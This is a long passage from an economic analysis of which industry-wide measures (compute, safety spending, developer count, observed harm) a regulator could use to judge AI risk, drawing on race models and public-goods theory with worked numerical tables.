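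A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is close to the middle of the best-known estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to efficiency growing 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

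In the welfare formula, e can therefore rise even if the chips stay the same. In an earlier example, total compute rose from 5 to 6 in a year and market surplus rose from 21.5 to 32. If e is 2 in both years, social welfare rises from 11.5 to 20. If harm depends on what models can do, and efficiency gains triple e to 6, welfare falls from 11.5 to −4, though buyers would presumably also pay more for better models, which would offset some of the fall. A regulator that kept using last year's e would conclude that welfare had risen when it had fallen.

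e doesn't have to rise as fast as efficiency, though. Heim and Koessler treat efficiency gains as an upper limit on how quickly a threshold would need to come down, since people may get better at defending themselves against a given level of capability. If AI helps those who secure computer systems more than those who attack them, for instance, a capability that was alarming two years ago may not be now. Efficiency gains also bring smaller developers within reach of a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

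Changes in efficiency matter less when a regulator judges a policy at a single date. A regulator that knows today's efficiency can work out whether a small tax would help today, whatever efficiency was last year. But a cap on total compute would quickly lose its effect. If efficiency triples every year, the gains offset a one-third cut in compute in about four and a half months.

A model can also be more capable than its predecessor while taking less compute to train. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released that February, but Epoch AI judged that it had probably taken less training compute. Epoch AI thought this was because OpenAI could gain more from post-training, the work that improves a model after its main training run, than from a bigger main run. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main run, partly because later fine-tuning typically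 used about 1 percent as much compute. They knew that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, but they didn't expect it to let models skip whole generations.

This is a bigger problem for thresholds than for totals. A threshold on the main run would rank the two models in the wrong order. OpenAI's total computing power, by contrast, grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a regulator tracking the total would have seen it rise along with the capabilities of OpenAI's models.

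### What to count

Developers have some freedom in how they report training compute, and a rule that imposes burdens based on the reported figure gives them a reason to use that freedom. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model reported to have cost under $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used as a teacher to improve V3.

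The measure would count all the compute a developer uses to create a model, including compute for teacher models, failed attempts and discarded versions. It would exclude the compute behind open models and data that the developer got from others for free. It would also exclude work that only reduces risks to society, because counting such work would discourage it. A hypothetical project, with figures in units of 10^24 operations, shows how much these choices matter.

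| Activity | Used | Main run only | Casper and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Post-training | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Failed attempts and discarded versions | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Training a teacher model | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Tests for national security risks | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 230 | 60 | 220 |

The project's total is well below a threshold of 10^26 operations (100 in the table) by one method and more than twice the threshold by the other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed rules that are closer to the narrow method and would leave out discarded versions. Casper and colleagues argue that these rules would let developers hide much of their work from regulators.

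Their own exemption for safety work could also be abused, since a developer could label capability research as safety research. They would therefore make developers justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors can check. They also want a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can substitute spending for compute and vice versa. Data written by people, for example, is expensive but takes no compute, while data generated by a model is cheap but takes a lot of compute.

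A regulator interested in the whole industry can avoid some of these arguments by counting chips, because it then doesn't have to decide which model a failed attempt belonged to. Adding up reports on individual models could also count a teacher model more than once, first for its own release and again for each model it helped to train. But a chip count includes every use of the chips, and Gan's scenario suggests that the regulator needs to know what those uses are.

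### Adjusted compute and research compute

Defenders of compute can reply that most of these problems call for measuring compute better rather than replacing it. One way is to adjust for efficiency by using "effective compute", the amount that would have been needed to get the same capability with the methods of some base year. If physical compute grows 3.3-fold in a year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows about tenfold.

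Heim and Koessler agree that effective compute is a better proxy for risk, but consider it much harder to measure. The difference in difficulty shows in the published ranges for yearly growth, where the top is about 1.5 times the bottom for physical compute and nearly three times the bottom for efficiency. Developers also keep their best methods secret, so outsiders are likely to learn about the latest gains last.

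The other option is to count only the compute that goes to capability research. In Gan's scenario this measure ranks the outcomes correctly on any given date, because the safer industry always does less research. It is also becoming easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of the largest developers use for research, training and serving customers.

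Past years are an unreliable guide to how a developer splits its compute between research and other uses. Gan's paper on how developers allocate compute cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024, but about half in 2025. If its total compute grew fourfold over that year and spending is a fair guide to use, its research compute grew about 2.7 times. A regulator that assumed a constant share would then have overestimated OpenAI's 2025 research compute by half.

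Company accounts can only put limits on how much compute goes to research. For example, the compute spending not assigned to paying customers in Anthropic's accounts covers free users and the company's own everyday use of its models as well as research. Gan also notes that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so chips that serve customers this month could do research next month. A regulator would therefore need continuing reports on how compute is used rather than a yearly estimate.

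Research compute also can't replace total compute in the welfare formula. Customers benefit today from the compute that serves them, and that compute also causes some of the harm, such as strain on the electricity grid or fraud by people using released models. The regulator would therefore need at least two totals, one for research and one for serving customers, and an estimate of the harm per unit of each.

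## Total safety spending as the measure

The harm done by a unit of compute depends partly on how much safety work developers do, so a regulator could also track the industry's total safety spending. This measure makes most sense if developers share what they learn. Suppose one developer publishes a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. The method is then what economists call a public good, because every other developer can use it without leaving less of it for others.

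If all safety work were like this, every developer would draw on the same stock of knowledge, and harm intensity would depend only on the sum of everyone's safety spending, G. Social welfare would be

W = C + P − e(G) × Q,

where e(G) falls as G rises, and developers' profits, P, are what they have left after paying for safety work. The regulator would need to know total safety spending and total compute, but not which developer spent what.

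### Who pays makes no difference

Warr's *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* (1983) showed that if people contribute voluntarily to a public good, moving income from one contributor to another doesn't change their total contribution. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986) showed how far this result extends.

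Suppose two developers have 120 between them to spend on safety and capability, and each one's payoff is its own capability spending multiplied by total safety spending. If a developer moves one unit from capability to safety, its payoff falls by the amount of total safety spending and rises by the amount of its own capability spending. It therefore stops moving money when those two amounts are equal.

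| Budgets | Safety spending | Capability spending | Total safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20 and 20 | 40 and 40 | 40 |
| 70 and 50 | 30 and 10 | 40 and 40 | 40 |
| 90 and 30 | 45 and 0 | 45 and 30 | 45 |

In the second row, the richer developer puts its extra 10 into safety, and the poorer one cuts its safety spending by 10. Neither changes its capability spending, so rivalry alone doesn't invalidate the result. The result fails in the third row, where the poorer developer has lost more than it was contributing to safety and has no safety spending left to cut.

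The result also requires that a unit of spending buys the same safety whoever spends it, and that developers care about total spending rather than their own contribution. A developer that funds safety research partly for its reputation wouldn't cut its spending by a dollar for each extra dollar a rival spends.

Government spending can make the developers' total misleading. If the government takes 10 from each developer in the first row and spends the 20 on safety research, each developer cuts its own safety spending by 10. A regulator that adds up the developers' reports would see the total fall from 40 to 20, although the amount of safety work hasn't changed. If the 20 comes from other taxpayers instead, the developers' combined spending falls only to 26.7, and total safety spending, including the government's 20, rises to 46.7.

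Even when total safety spending is the right thing to measure, it can be too low. Developers that maximised their joint payoff in this example would spend 60 on safety rather than 40, and would still ignore harm to everyone else.

Published research fits these conditions best. Much other safety work, such as testing a model before release or monitoring it in use, mainly reduces the danger from that one model.

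### Proposed shares and published figures

Most proposals for safety spending set a share rather than a total. Gan's paper on how developers allocate compute cites several such proposals. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research.

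OpenAI pledged a fifth of a fixed stock of compute to safety research. If a developer's compute triples every year, a fifth of the original stock is only about 2.2 percent of the total two years later. A developer could therefore keep such a pledge in full while safety research became a tiny part of its work.

The most useful published figure is probably Anthropic's report that safety received 6 percent of its research compute in one week, though the figure relies on best-effort labels. About 73 percent of the company's compute didn't serve paying customers in the first half of 2026. If research used all of that, safety would have received about 4.4 percent of the company's total compute. The third of research compute that Bengio and colleagues want for safety would be about 24 percent of the total.

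No comparable figures over time appear to exist for developers' safety spending, so a regulator couldn't calculate the industry's total today or tell how fast it is changing. Better financial reporting wouldn't be enough to fix this, because Anthropic says it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

### The total and the ratio

Suppose safety compute across the industry doubles from 5 to 10 units, while compute for capability research quadruples from 50 to 200. Total safety spending has doubled, but it has fallen from 10 to 5 percent of capability spending.

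Whether this change makes a disaster less likely depends on θ, which in Jensen and colleagues' race model describes how much harder it gets to make a model safe as its performance improves. If safety and performance both have square-root returns to compute, the change multiplies each developer's odds against causing a disaster by 1.41 ÷ 2^θ. These odds improve if θ is below 0.5 and get worse if θ is above 0.5. If θ is 1, the odds depend only on the ratio, and the total adds no information.

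The ratio of safety to capability research can rise because developers do less capability research, even if they also do less safety research. Without an estimate of θ, a regulator couldn't tell whether the change made disaster more or less likely.

### Raising every developer's safety share

A legal minimum would raise the ratio if developers kept their capability research the same. Gan uses the racing model from the last section to test what happens if they don't. When a rule raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. If developers also followed a common rule on research shares, the chance would fall to 4.1 percent.

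Part of the reason is that safety compute has diminishing returns in the model. At the original safety share, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share. Five times as much safety compute therefore makes safety learning only 62 percent faster. Gan's formulas imply that the chance of catastrophe would have fallen to about 46 percent if developers had kept 50 percent of their compute in capability research.

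Faster safety learning leads developers to race faster. They still accept another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Each month of delay now removes a larger fraction of the danger ahead, but there is less danger left to remove. At racing speed the second effect is slightly stronger, so the reduction from another month falls short of that threshold. The reward for arriving before rivals hasn't changed, so developers move compute into capability research until they reach the ceiling of 75 percent. They get through the dangerous period in about 16 months instead of 18, which cancels roughly a quarter of the gain from the extra safety work.

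The offset is therefore only a small part of the gap between 53.6 and 4.1 percent. Most of the gap exists because developers were already racing before the rule and would continue to race under it. Gan also concludes that the audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence might increase safety effort but would leave developers with just as much to gain from speed.

The table compares these outcomes with a case in which the commercial prize doesn't depend on who arrives first. The ratios are calculated from Gan's shares.

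| | Safety share | Research share | Safety ÷ research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 5% | 50% | 0.10 | 75% |
| Racing | 10% | 58.9% | 0.17 | 67.5% |
| Racing | 25% | 75% | 0.33 | 53.6% |
| No prize for speed | 5% | 0.33% | 15 | 11.8% |
| No prize for speed | 25% | 2.71% | 9 | 8.2% |
| Common rule | 5% | 0.06% | about 80 | 5.8% |

Compute grows along the same path in every row, so on any date during the dangerous period, the racing industry with a 25 percent safety share spends five times as much on safety as the industry under the common rule in the last row. The racing industry is also about nine times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The ratio ranks those two correctly, but it fails when there is no prize for speed. In that case, developers respond to a higher safety share by doing much more capability research, from a very low base, so the ratio falls even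 though the danger falls too.

The model probably exaggerates how far developers would speed up. At a 25 percent safety share and a 75 percent research share, customers get no compute. Developers in the model accept this because their payoffs don't include revenue from customers during the race, but real developers need that revenue to pay for their chips. Because the payoffs omit this revenue, Gan also has to fix the safety share by assumption. Developers that could choose it would move compute from customers to safety.

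Safety learning in this model also depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount. During the 18-month race, safety compute grows eightfold at a constant 5 percent share, but knowledge accumulates no faster at the end than at the start. A regulator who tracked total safety compute would therefore overestimate progress. In his paper on allocating compute, Gan tries a version in which the half of learning that needs compute also grows with the square root of the total stock. The chance of catastrophe at full speed then falls from 75 to 59 percent, so the result depends heavily on whether safety research benefits from the amount of compute as well as the share.

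### Where the safety compute comes from

A developer that wants more compute for safety has to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan compares these two sources for a single developer. In this model, the regulator minimises the chance of catastrophe, but it can't delay any level of capability by more than 12 months or reduce the value of the services customers receive during the dangerous period by more than 11.5 percent.

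If developers take the compute for safety from customers, every level of capability arrives on the same date as before. If they take it from capability research, progress slows, so they know more about safety by the time they reach each level. They also spend longer at each level, which adds some danger. With the baseline numbers, the benefit of knowing more is much larger than the added danger, and a unit of safety compute taken from research reduces hazard by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers.

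| | Research | Safety | Customers | Delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra safety compute | 50% | 5% | 45% | None | 75% |
| Customers pay | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | None | 57.7% |
| Research pays | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 1.2 months | 54.8% |
| Customers pay, mostly early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | None | 52.1% |

The second and third rows have almost the same safety share. The third is safer despite having slightly less safety compute on any given date, because the developer also slows down.

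Timing matters even more. In the last row, the developer spends heavily on safety for about the first 12 months and then returns to 5 percent. Because compute doubles every six months, the developer uses about 5 percent less safety compute over the whole period than in the second row, yet the chance of catastrophe is 5.5 percentage points lower. Knowledge gained early reduces all the danger that comes later. Early safety work also takes less away from customers, because the developer has less compute then and its weaker models provide less valuable services.

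Taking safety compute from research isn't always better than taking it from customers, because it delays the finished technology. In the baseline, safety compute should come only from customers if they would receive more than 63.5 percent of compute once capability research is no longer needed. Below that level, it should come from research too. The third row assumes that customers could use no more than their original 45 percent. If they could use all the compute that research freed up, the best constant rule would be the one in the second row.

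The answer also depends on how much compute research uses initially. If capability research uses more than 64 percent of compute, slowing it loses relatively little time, and it should contribute regardless of what customers can use later. Gan concludes that Anthropic's 2026 accounts point this way, though they don't show research separately.

### Safety spending by the firms that use the models

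A total limited to developers would miss the safety work of downstream firms, which build products on developers' models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* describes one developer that serves several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. The developer's safety training helps every firm, while a firm's own training helps only its own product. The safety level of a firm's product is

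k + n^ρ,

where k is the amount of safety data the firm adds and n is the developer's amount, starting from 1 before it adds any. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general safety data is less useful for a particular product than the firm's own.

Each firm tops up the developer's work until its product reaches the safety level that is most profitable for the firm. Suppose there are three firms, each wants a level of 10, and ρ is 0.5. If the developer adds nothing, n stays at 1 and contributes 1 to the level of every product, so each firm adds 9, for a total of 27. If a regulator then makes the developer add 24 units, n rises to 25 and contributes 5, so each firm adds only 5. Total investment has risen from 27 to 39, but every product is as safe as before.

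Safety can also improve while profits fall. Accidents cost a firm money, so a firm with a safer product has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole, so competition generally pushes downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

Suppose three firms sell close substitutes (0.9 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), accident costs are inversely proportional to the safety level, and the developer's investment is small and fixed. If industry profit is highest at a safety level of 100, the model implies that market welfare is highest at about 155 and that firms choose about 162. Raising safety from 100 to 155 increases market welfare but lowers profit, and raising it further to 162 lowers both. With less similar products (0.5 on the scale), competition would push safety past the level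 that is best for market welfare only if there were at least eight firms.

"Market welfare" here leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers, and the model doesn't cover catastrophes. The best level for society could therefore be well above 162.

The developer may invest too little in safety because it chooses its investment before bargaining with downstream firms over fees, and those firms keep part of the benefit. Total safety spending could therefore include too much by downstream firms and too little by the developer.

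### When a minimum lowers safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a legal safety minimum imposed only on downstream firms can make products less safe. In its simplest model, a developer first raises a product's safety from zero, and a downstream firm then raises it further. The cost to each is the square of the amount it adds. Revenue equals the final safety level, and the two share it in a proportion they agree on beforehand.

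If the developer and the downstream firm share revenue equally and there is no minimum safety level, each adds 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. Even though the product already exceeds this minimum, the developer can now stop investing in safety and rely on the law to make the downstream firm provide all the required safety. The firm complies because it still makes a tiny profit. The spending and profits below follow from the model's formulas.

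| | No minimum | Minimum of 0.49 for the downstream firm | Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety after the developer's work | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Total safety spending | 0.125 | 0.240 | 0.500 |
| Developer's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| Downstream firm's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0.250 |

Total safety spending nearly doubles in the second column while safety falls. Costs rise steeply with the amount of safety each company adds, so it is much more expensive for one company to do all the work than for two to share it. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in the same way. A minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by 24 percent.

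Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum will backfire whenever both companies get some of the revenue, costs have this form, and the rule applies only to the downstream firm. The minimum has to be below the safety level the companies would have reached without it. The range of minimums that backfire is narrower when the downstream firm gets most of the revenue.

Legal minimums for both companies can make everyone better off, as in the last column, because each company can then rely on the other to invest. Both would earn more if they both invested more, but without a rule, the downstream firm would do better to cut its own investment once the developer had invested.

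Weak minimums don't backfire in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* because downstream firms already make up for whatever safety work the developer leaves undone, so a minimum below the level they choose changes nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a downstream firm without a legal minimum adds the same amount of safety work however little the developer has done. The developer therefore has a reason not to cut its own safety work, since the product would become less safe and bring in less revenue, but a weak minimum removes that reason.

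Neither model has been tested against data on AI companies. A travel agency could probably correct a chatbot that gives bad advice about cancellations, so the first model may describe such problems better than the second. The agency would have much more trouble correcting a chatbot that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards.

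## The number and relative size of developers as the measure

A regulator can count developers and look up their sales without relying on how they label their spending. If having more developers makes competition more intense, the count could also help the regulator estimate safety work that outsiders can't see. Competition could discourage this work because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

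### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a simple game. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and an upper limit, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

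Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by the upper limit on capability, however many rivals it has. But the cut only hurts the team if it wins, which happens one time in N when there are N teams. Adding teams therefore makes it cheaper to cut corners without making it any less useful. The costs and benefits balance when

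safety = upper limit on capability ÷ (enmity × N),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

The effect of extra teams also depends on what the teams know. The table uses the paper's formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Upper limit on capability | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
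| Only its own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 6 | 8% | 19% |
| Only its own capability | 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% |

In the last row, more teams make a disaster less likely, because only teams with low capability take risks and one of them is less likely to win when there are more teams. So even in the model that started this literature, a regulator would need to know something about the technology and about what developers know before it could draw any conclusion from the number of teams.

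### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI, once built, ends in "doom", but delays its arrival. If more firms divide the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction of its budget on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

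The model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. In larger markets they still race, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. According to Dziuda, in an article by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

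Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It can also lower doom risk when the number of firms is below the critical size, but it raises that risk when the number is above it.

A stripped-down example, which is not the paper's own model, shows how this can happen. Whoever builds AGI first wins a prize of 1 if there is no disaster, while a disaster costs every developer 1. The chance of disaster is the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed. A developer working alone and spending everything on speed would take 10 years on average, and all developers discount the future at 10 percent a year. If each chooses the speed share x that maximises its own expected payoff, the equilibrium solves

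(3N − 1)x² − (N − 1 − 4d)x − d = 0,

where d is 1 at first and 0.1 if every developer has ten times the resources.

| Developers | Chance of disaster | With ten times the resources each | Average wait | With ten times the resources each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 21 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 13 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 | 27.4% | 29.1% | 6 years | 0.6 years |

The critical number of developers here is three, because each then has a 25 percent chance of winning the prize safely and a 25 percent chance of suffering a disaster. On average, each developer therefore neither gains nor loses when somebody builds AGI.

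With two developers, each expects to gain and loses by waiting, so both hurry. Extra resources shorten the wait anyway, so the developers can devote a larger share to safety. With six, each expects to lose, so they welcome delay and have a reason to hold back. Extra resources reduce the delay that holding back produces, so they hold back less.

Neither total resources nor the number of developers is enough on its own to rank these markets. Two developers with the same total resources as the six in the first column would face a 22.7 percent chance of disaster, compared with 27.4 percent for the six. Five developers with ten times the resources each would face a 28.2 percent chance, which is also higher than for the six.

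This example makes risk depend on the share of resources that goes to safety. If the amount also mattered, extra resources would do more good. The critical number also depends on how bad a disaster would be for developers, and would be six if each developer's loss from a disaster equaled only a quarter of the prize. A regulator can count developers, but it can't easily tell whether the count is above or below the critical number. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI differently, but also finds that players deploy the technology early despite a negative expected value, in what it calls the "suicide region".

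Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources and credible commitments to caution can each improve welfare in some circumstances. Adding a government-backed developer that puts safety ahead of speed can also do so, because private competitors may respond by becoming more careful, which would make the race safer.

### When each developer brings its own compute

A new developer may also add to the industry's resources instead of dividing them. In Gan's racing model, each new developer brings its own compute and technology, so total compute rises with the number of developers.

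Gan first assumes that each of N developers carries one Nth of the industry's hazard. If they all kept the same research share, adding a developer wouldn't change the total danger, so any increase comes from how developers behave. The cut in cumulative hazard that a developer requires before accepting another month of delay, 8.3 percentage points with three developers, is in general

0.25 × N + 7.5 × (N − 1) × 3/(3 + N).

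Both terms grow with the number of developers, N, because each developer then takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it adds and has more rivals to take the prize from.

| Developers | Required cut in hazard | Research share | Months to the end | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

A fifth developer changes nothing, since four already put everything except their fixed 5 percent for safety into capability research.

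In the second version, every new developer adds its own hazard, equal to a third of what three developers create together. Each developer then takes into account the same fraction of the hazard it adds, however many rivals it has. Its reward for speed is highest with three developers and falls after that, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the industry stands to gain. With five developers, the required cut drops to 7.5. Interpolating from Gan's other figures gives a research share of roughly 35 percent for that cut.

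With five developers, each races less hard than with three, but more of them are creating hazard, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 percent to about 87 percent, by the same interpolation. Gan finds that total risk increases with each developer added, from one to five, but presents this as a result for these numbers, not as a general rule.

### The same number, a different race

Gan's results also depend on how much an early arrival helps a developer win the prize. At baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. If the contest were half as decisive, so that a year multiplied the odds by about 1.6, the chance of catastrophe with three developers would be 49 percent, lower than the 53 percent with two developers at baseline. Ranking these two markets by their number of developers would wrongly make the three-developer market look riskier.

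The number of developers would stop mattering if all of them published their capability findings immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added, because that research would advance everyone's models. They would slow to the pace of the common rule, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan calls this an ideal case. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

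In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), there are always two firms, but the outcomes range from an early stop to certain disaster. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where the danger of going further would outweigh the extra profit even if the rival's technology stayed frozen. If each firm learns of the other's stop slowly enough, neither has much reason to stop first, and in some equilibria they race until disaster strikes. They race to disaster in every equilibrium if each firm has too little trust that its rival is rational enough to stop.

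The effect of better information therefore depends on the model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know how capable they are take more risks than teams that know nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, prompt news that a rival has stopped makes stopping easier. At middling levels of trust, however, somewhat faster news can first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop.

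Relative size matters too, if it reflects a lead in capability. When teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model know everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by the teams' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 means an 80 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.4 means a 20 percent chance. A narrow lead is dangerous because the runner-up could overtake by cutting safety, so the leader cuts its own safety until the runner-up would no longer gain by doing so.

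A lead doesn't always make a race less intense, though. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.

### Lower prices and higher risk

Competition authorities usually welcome more rivals because they lower prices. The next table combines Gan's results with the Cournot market from earlier, in which a = 10, b = 1 and every developer has a unit cost of 2. Gan's model has no prices, so the combination is only an illustration.

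| Developers | HHI | Price | Consumers' gains | Market surplus | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.67 | 14.2 | 28.4 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 4.00 | 18.0 | 30.0 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.60 | 20.5 | 30.7 | 81% |

As HHI falls, consumers pay less but the risk of catastrophe rises. A regulator choosing between two developers and three would have to weigh 1.6 more market surplus a year against 22 percentage points more risk. If the difference in surplus lasted ten years, three developers would be better only if a catastrophe cost less than about 71, which is less than two and a half years of the market's surplus. This ignores discounting and what customers lose by waiting longer for better models. If the difference in risk were only 0.1 percentage points, the break-even cost would be about 520 years of surplus. The regulator can't tell from HHI which difference in risk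 is closer to the truth.

More rivals may not even help today's customers. In Gan's model, each developer leaves 84 percent of its compute for customers when there are two developers, 45 percent when there are three, and none when there are four. The total left for customers therefore falls from 1.68 times one developer's compute to 1.35 times and then to zero, although customers get better models sooner. Gan's model exaggerates this effect because real developers need revenue, but a Cournot model leaves the effect out entirely.

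Some policies could lower both prices and risk. Gan suggests that arriving first might not decide who leads, partly because customers can switch to a later model. If so, rules that make switching easier would make arriving first less decisive, and would probably also force developers to compete harder on price. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, competition tends to raise downstream firms' safety investment, so a regulator counting firms should count these separately from developers.

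HHI also leaves out some of the developers that matter most for the race. A well-funded company that trains advanced models but doesn't sell them yet has no market share, so its arrival leaves HHI unchanged, even though it may make the other developers speed up. Counting developers directly would include it, but the regulator would then have to decide how advanced a company's models must be for it to count.

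Agreements to slow down make the conflict with competition policy more direct. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an antitrust waiver that would let developers in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of progress. Such an agreement could greatly reduce risk without changing HHI or the number of developers. It could also let developers coordinate on prices, so Gan separates standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output. He adds that his model doesn't prove an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

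## Observed harm across the industry as the measure

Compute, safety spending and the number of developers are all possible causes of harm, so a regulator that tracks them still has to guess how much harm they lead to. It could instead add up the damage after it happens. If the total observed harm is H, then

W = C + P − H,

and the regulator doesn't need to know who caused what. Total harm can distinguish the two markets in the first section that had the same total compute but harm of 200 and 140. It also reflects each developer's safety quality, a_i, which outsiders can't see.

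Social welfare depends on expected harm, but H is the harm that actually occurred. The two are close when harms are small, frequent and independent. If developers cause 1,000 such accidents a year on average, the actual number will usually be within about 60 of that. But when an accident happens once a century on average, most years have none, so the regulator learns almost nothing about the risk from a year without one.

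### Charging every farm for the whole river

The best-developed theory of regulating by total harm is about farm runoff. A regulator can measure the fertiliser in a river but can't afford to trace how much came from each farm. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed basing every farm's payment on the total in the river, now known as an ambient tax. She published a journal version in 1988, a year after Meran and Schwalbe published a similar scheme.

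Both schemes resemble one in Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which studies groups in which nobody can observe each member's effort. If workers share the value of what they produce, each gets only part of what their own extra effort adds, so they all work too little. Holmström showed that a group can avoid this if its members' payments don't have to add up to the value of the output.

For farms, let x_i be farm i's runoff, R_i(x_i) its profit before tax, and X the total runoff. Each unit of runoff does harm d. Society wants a farm to stop when one more unit of runoff would add less than d to its profit. Under an ambient tax at rate t, the farm keeps

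R_i(x_i) − tX.

Each extra unit of a polluter's own runoff raises X by one and its bill by t. The polluter therefore increases its runoff only until the extra profit from another unit equals t, so the regulator only has to set t equal to d.

Suppose there are three farms, an extra unit of runoff adds 10 − x_i to a farm's profit, and d is 4.

| | Runoff per farm | Total runoff | Harm | Each farm's bill | Total payments |
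|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 10 | 30 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Farms split the cost of the harm | 8.7 | 26 | 104 | 34.7 | 104 |
| Ambient tax of 4 | 6 | 18 | 72 | 72 | 216 |
| Ambient tax of 4, only above a total of 18 | 6 | 18 | 72 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the cost fails because each farm pays for only a third of the harm that its extra runoff does. The ambient tax corrects this by charging every farm for all of the harm. Each of the three farms therefore pays 72, which is what all three together would pay if the regulator could meter each one. Each farm earns only 42 before tax, so the tax would put it out of business.

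Segerson's scheme avoids this by taxing only the difference between the total and a target. At the target nobody pays, but an extra unit of runoff still costs each farm 4. Her version also pays farms when the total is below the target, but she warns that these subsidies could far exceed the benefit because every farm gets credit for the whole reduction. Alternatively, the regulator could fine every farm a fixed amount when the total exceeds the target. Because weather also affects the river, a farm can make the fine less likely by cutting its runoff, but can't rule it out.

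### When the tax works

An ambient tax works only if firms realise that they affect the total. Drivers in a large city don't, so an ambient tax on traffic fumes wouldn't change how much they drive. The few developers of the most advanced AI models would meet this condition more easily than most polluters.

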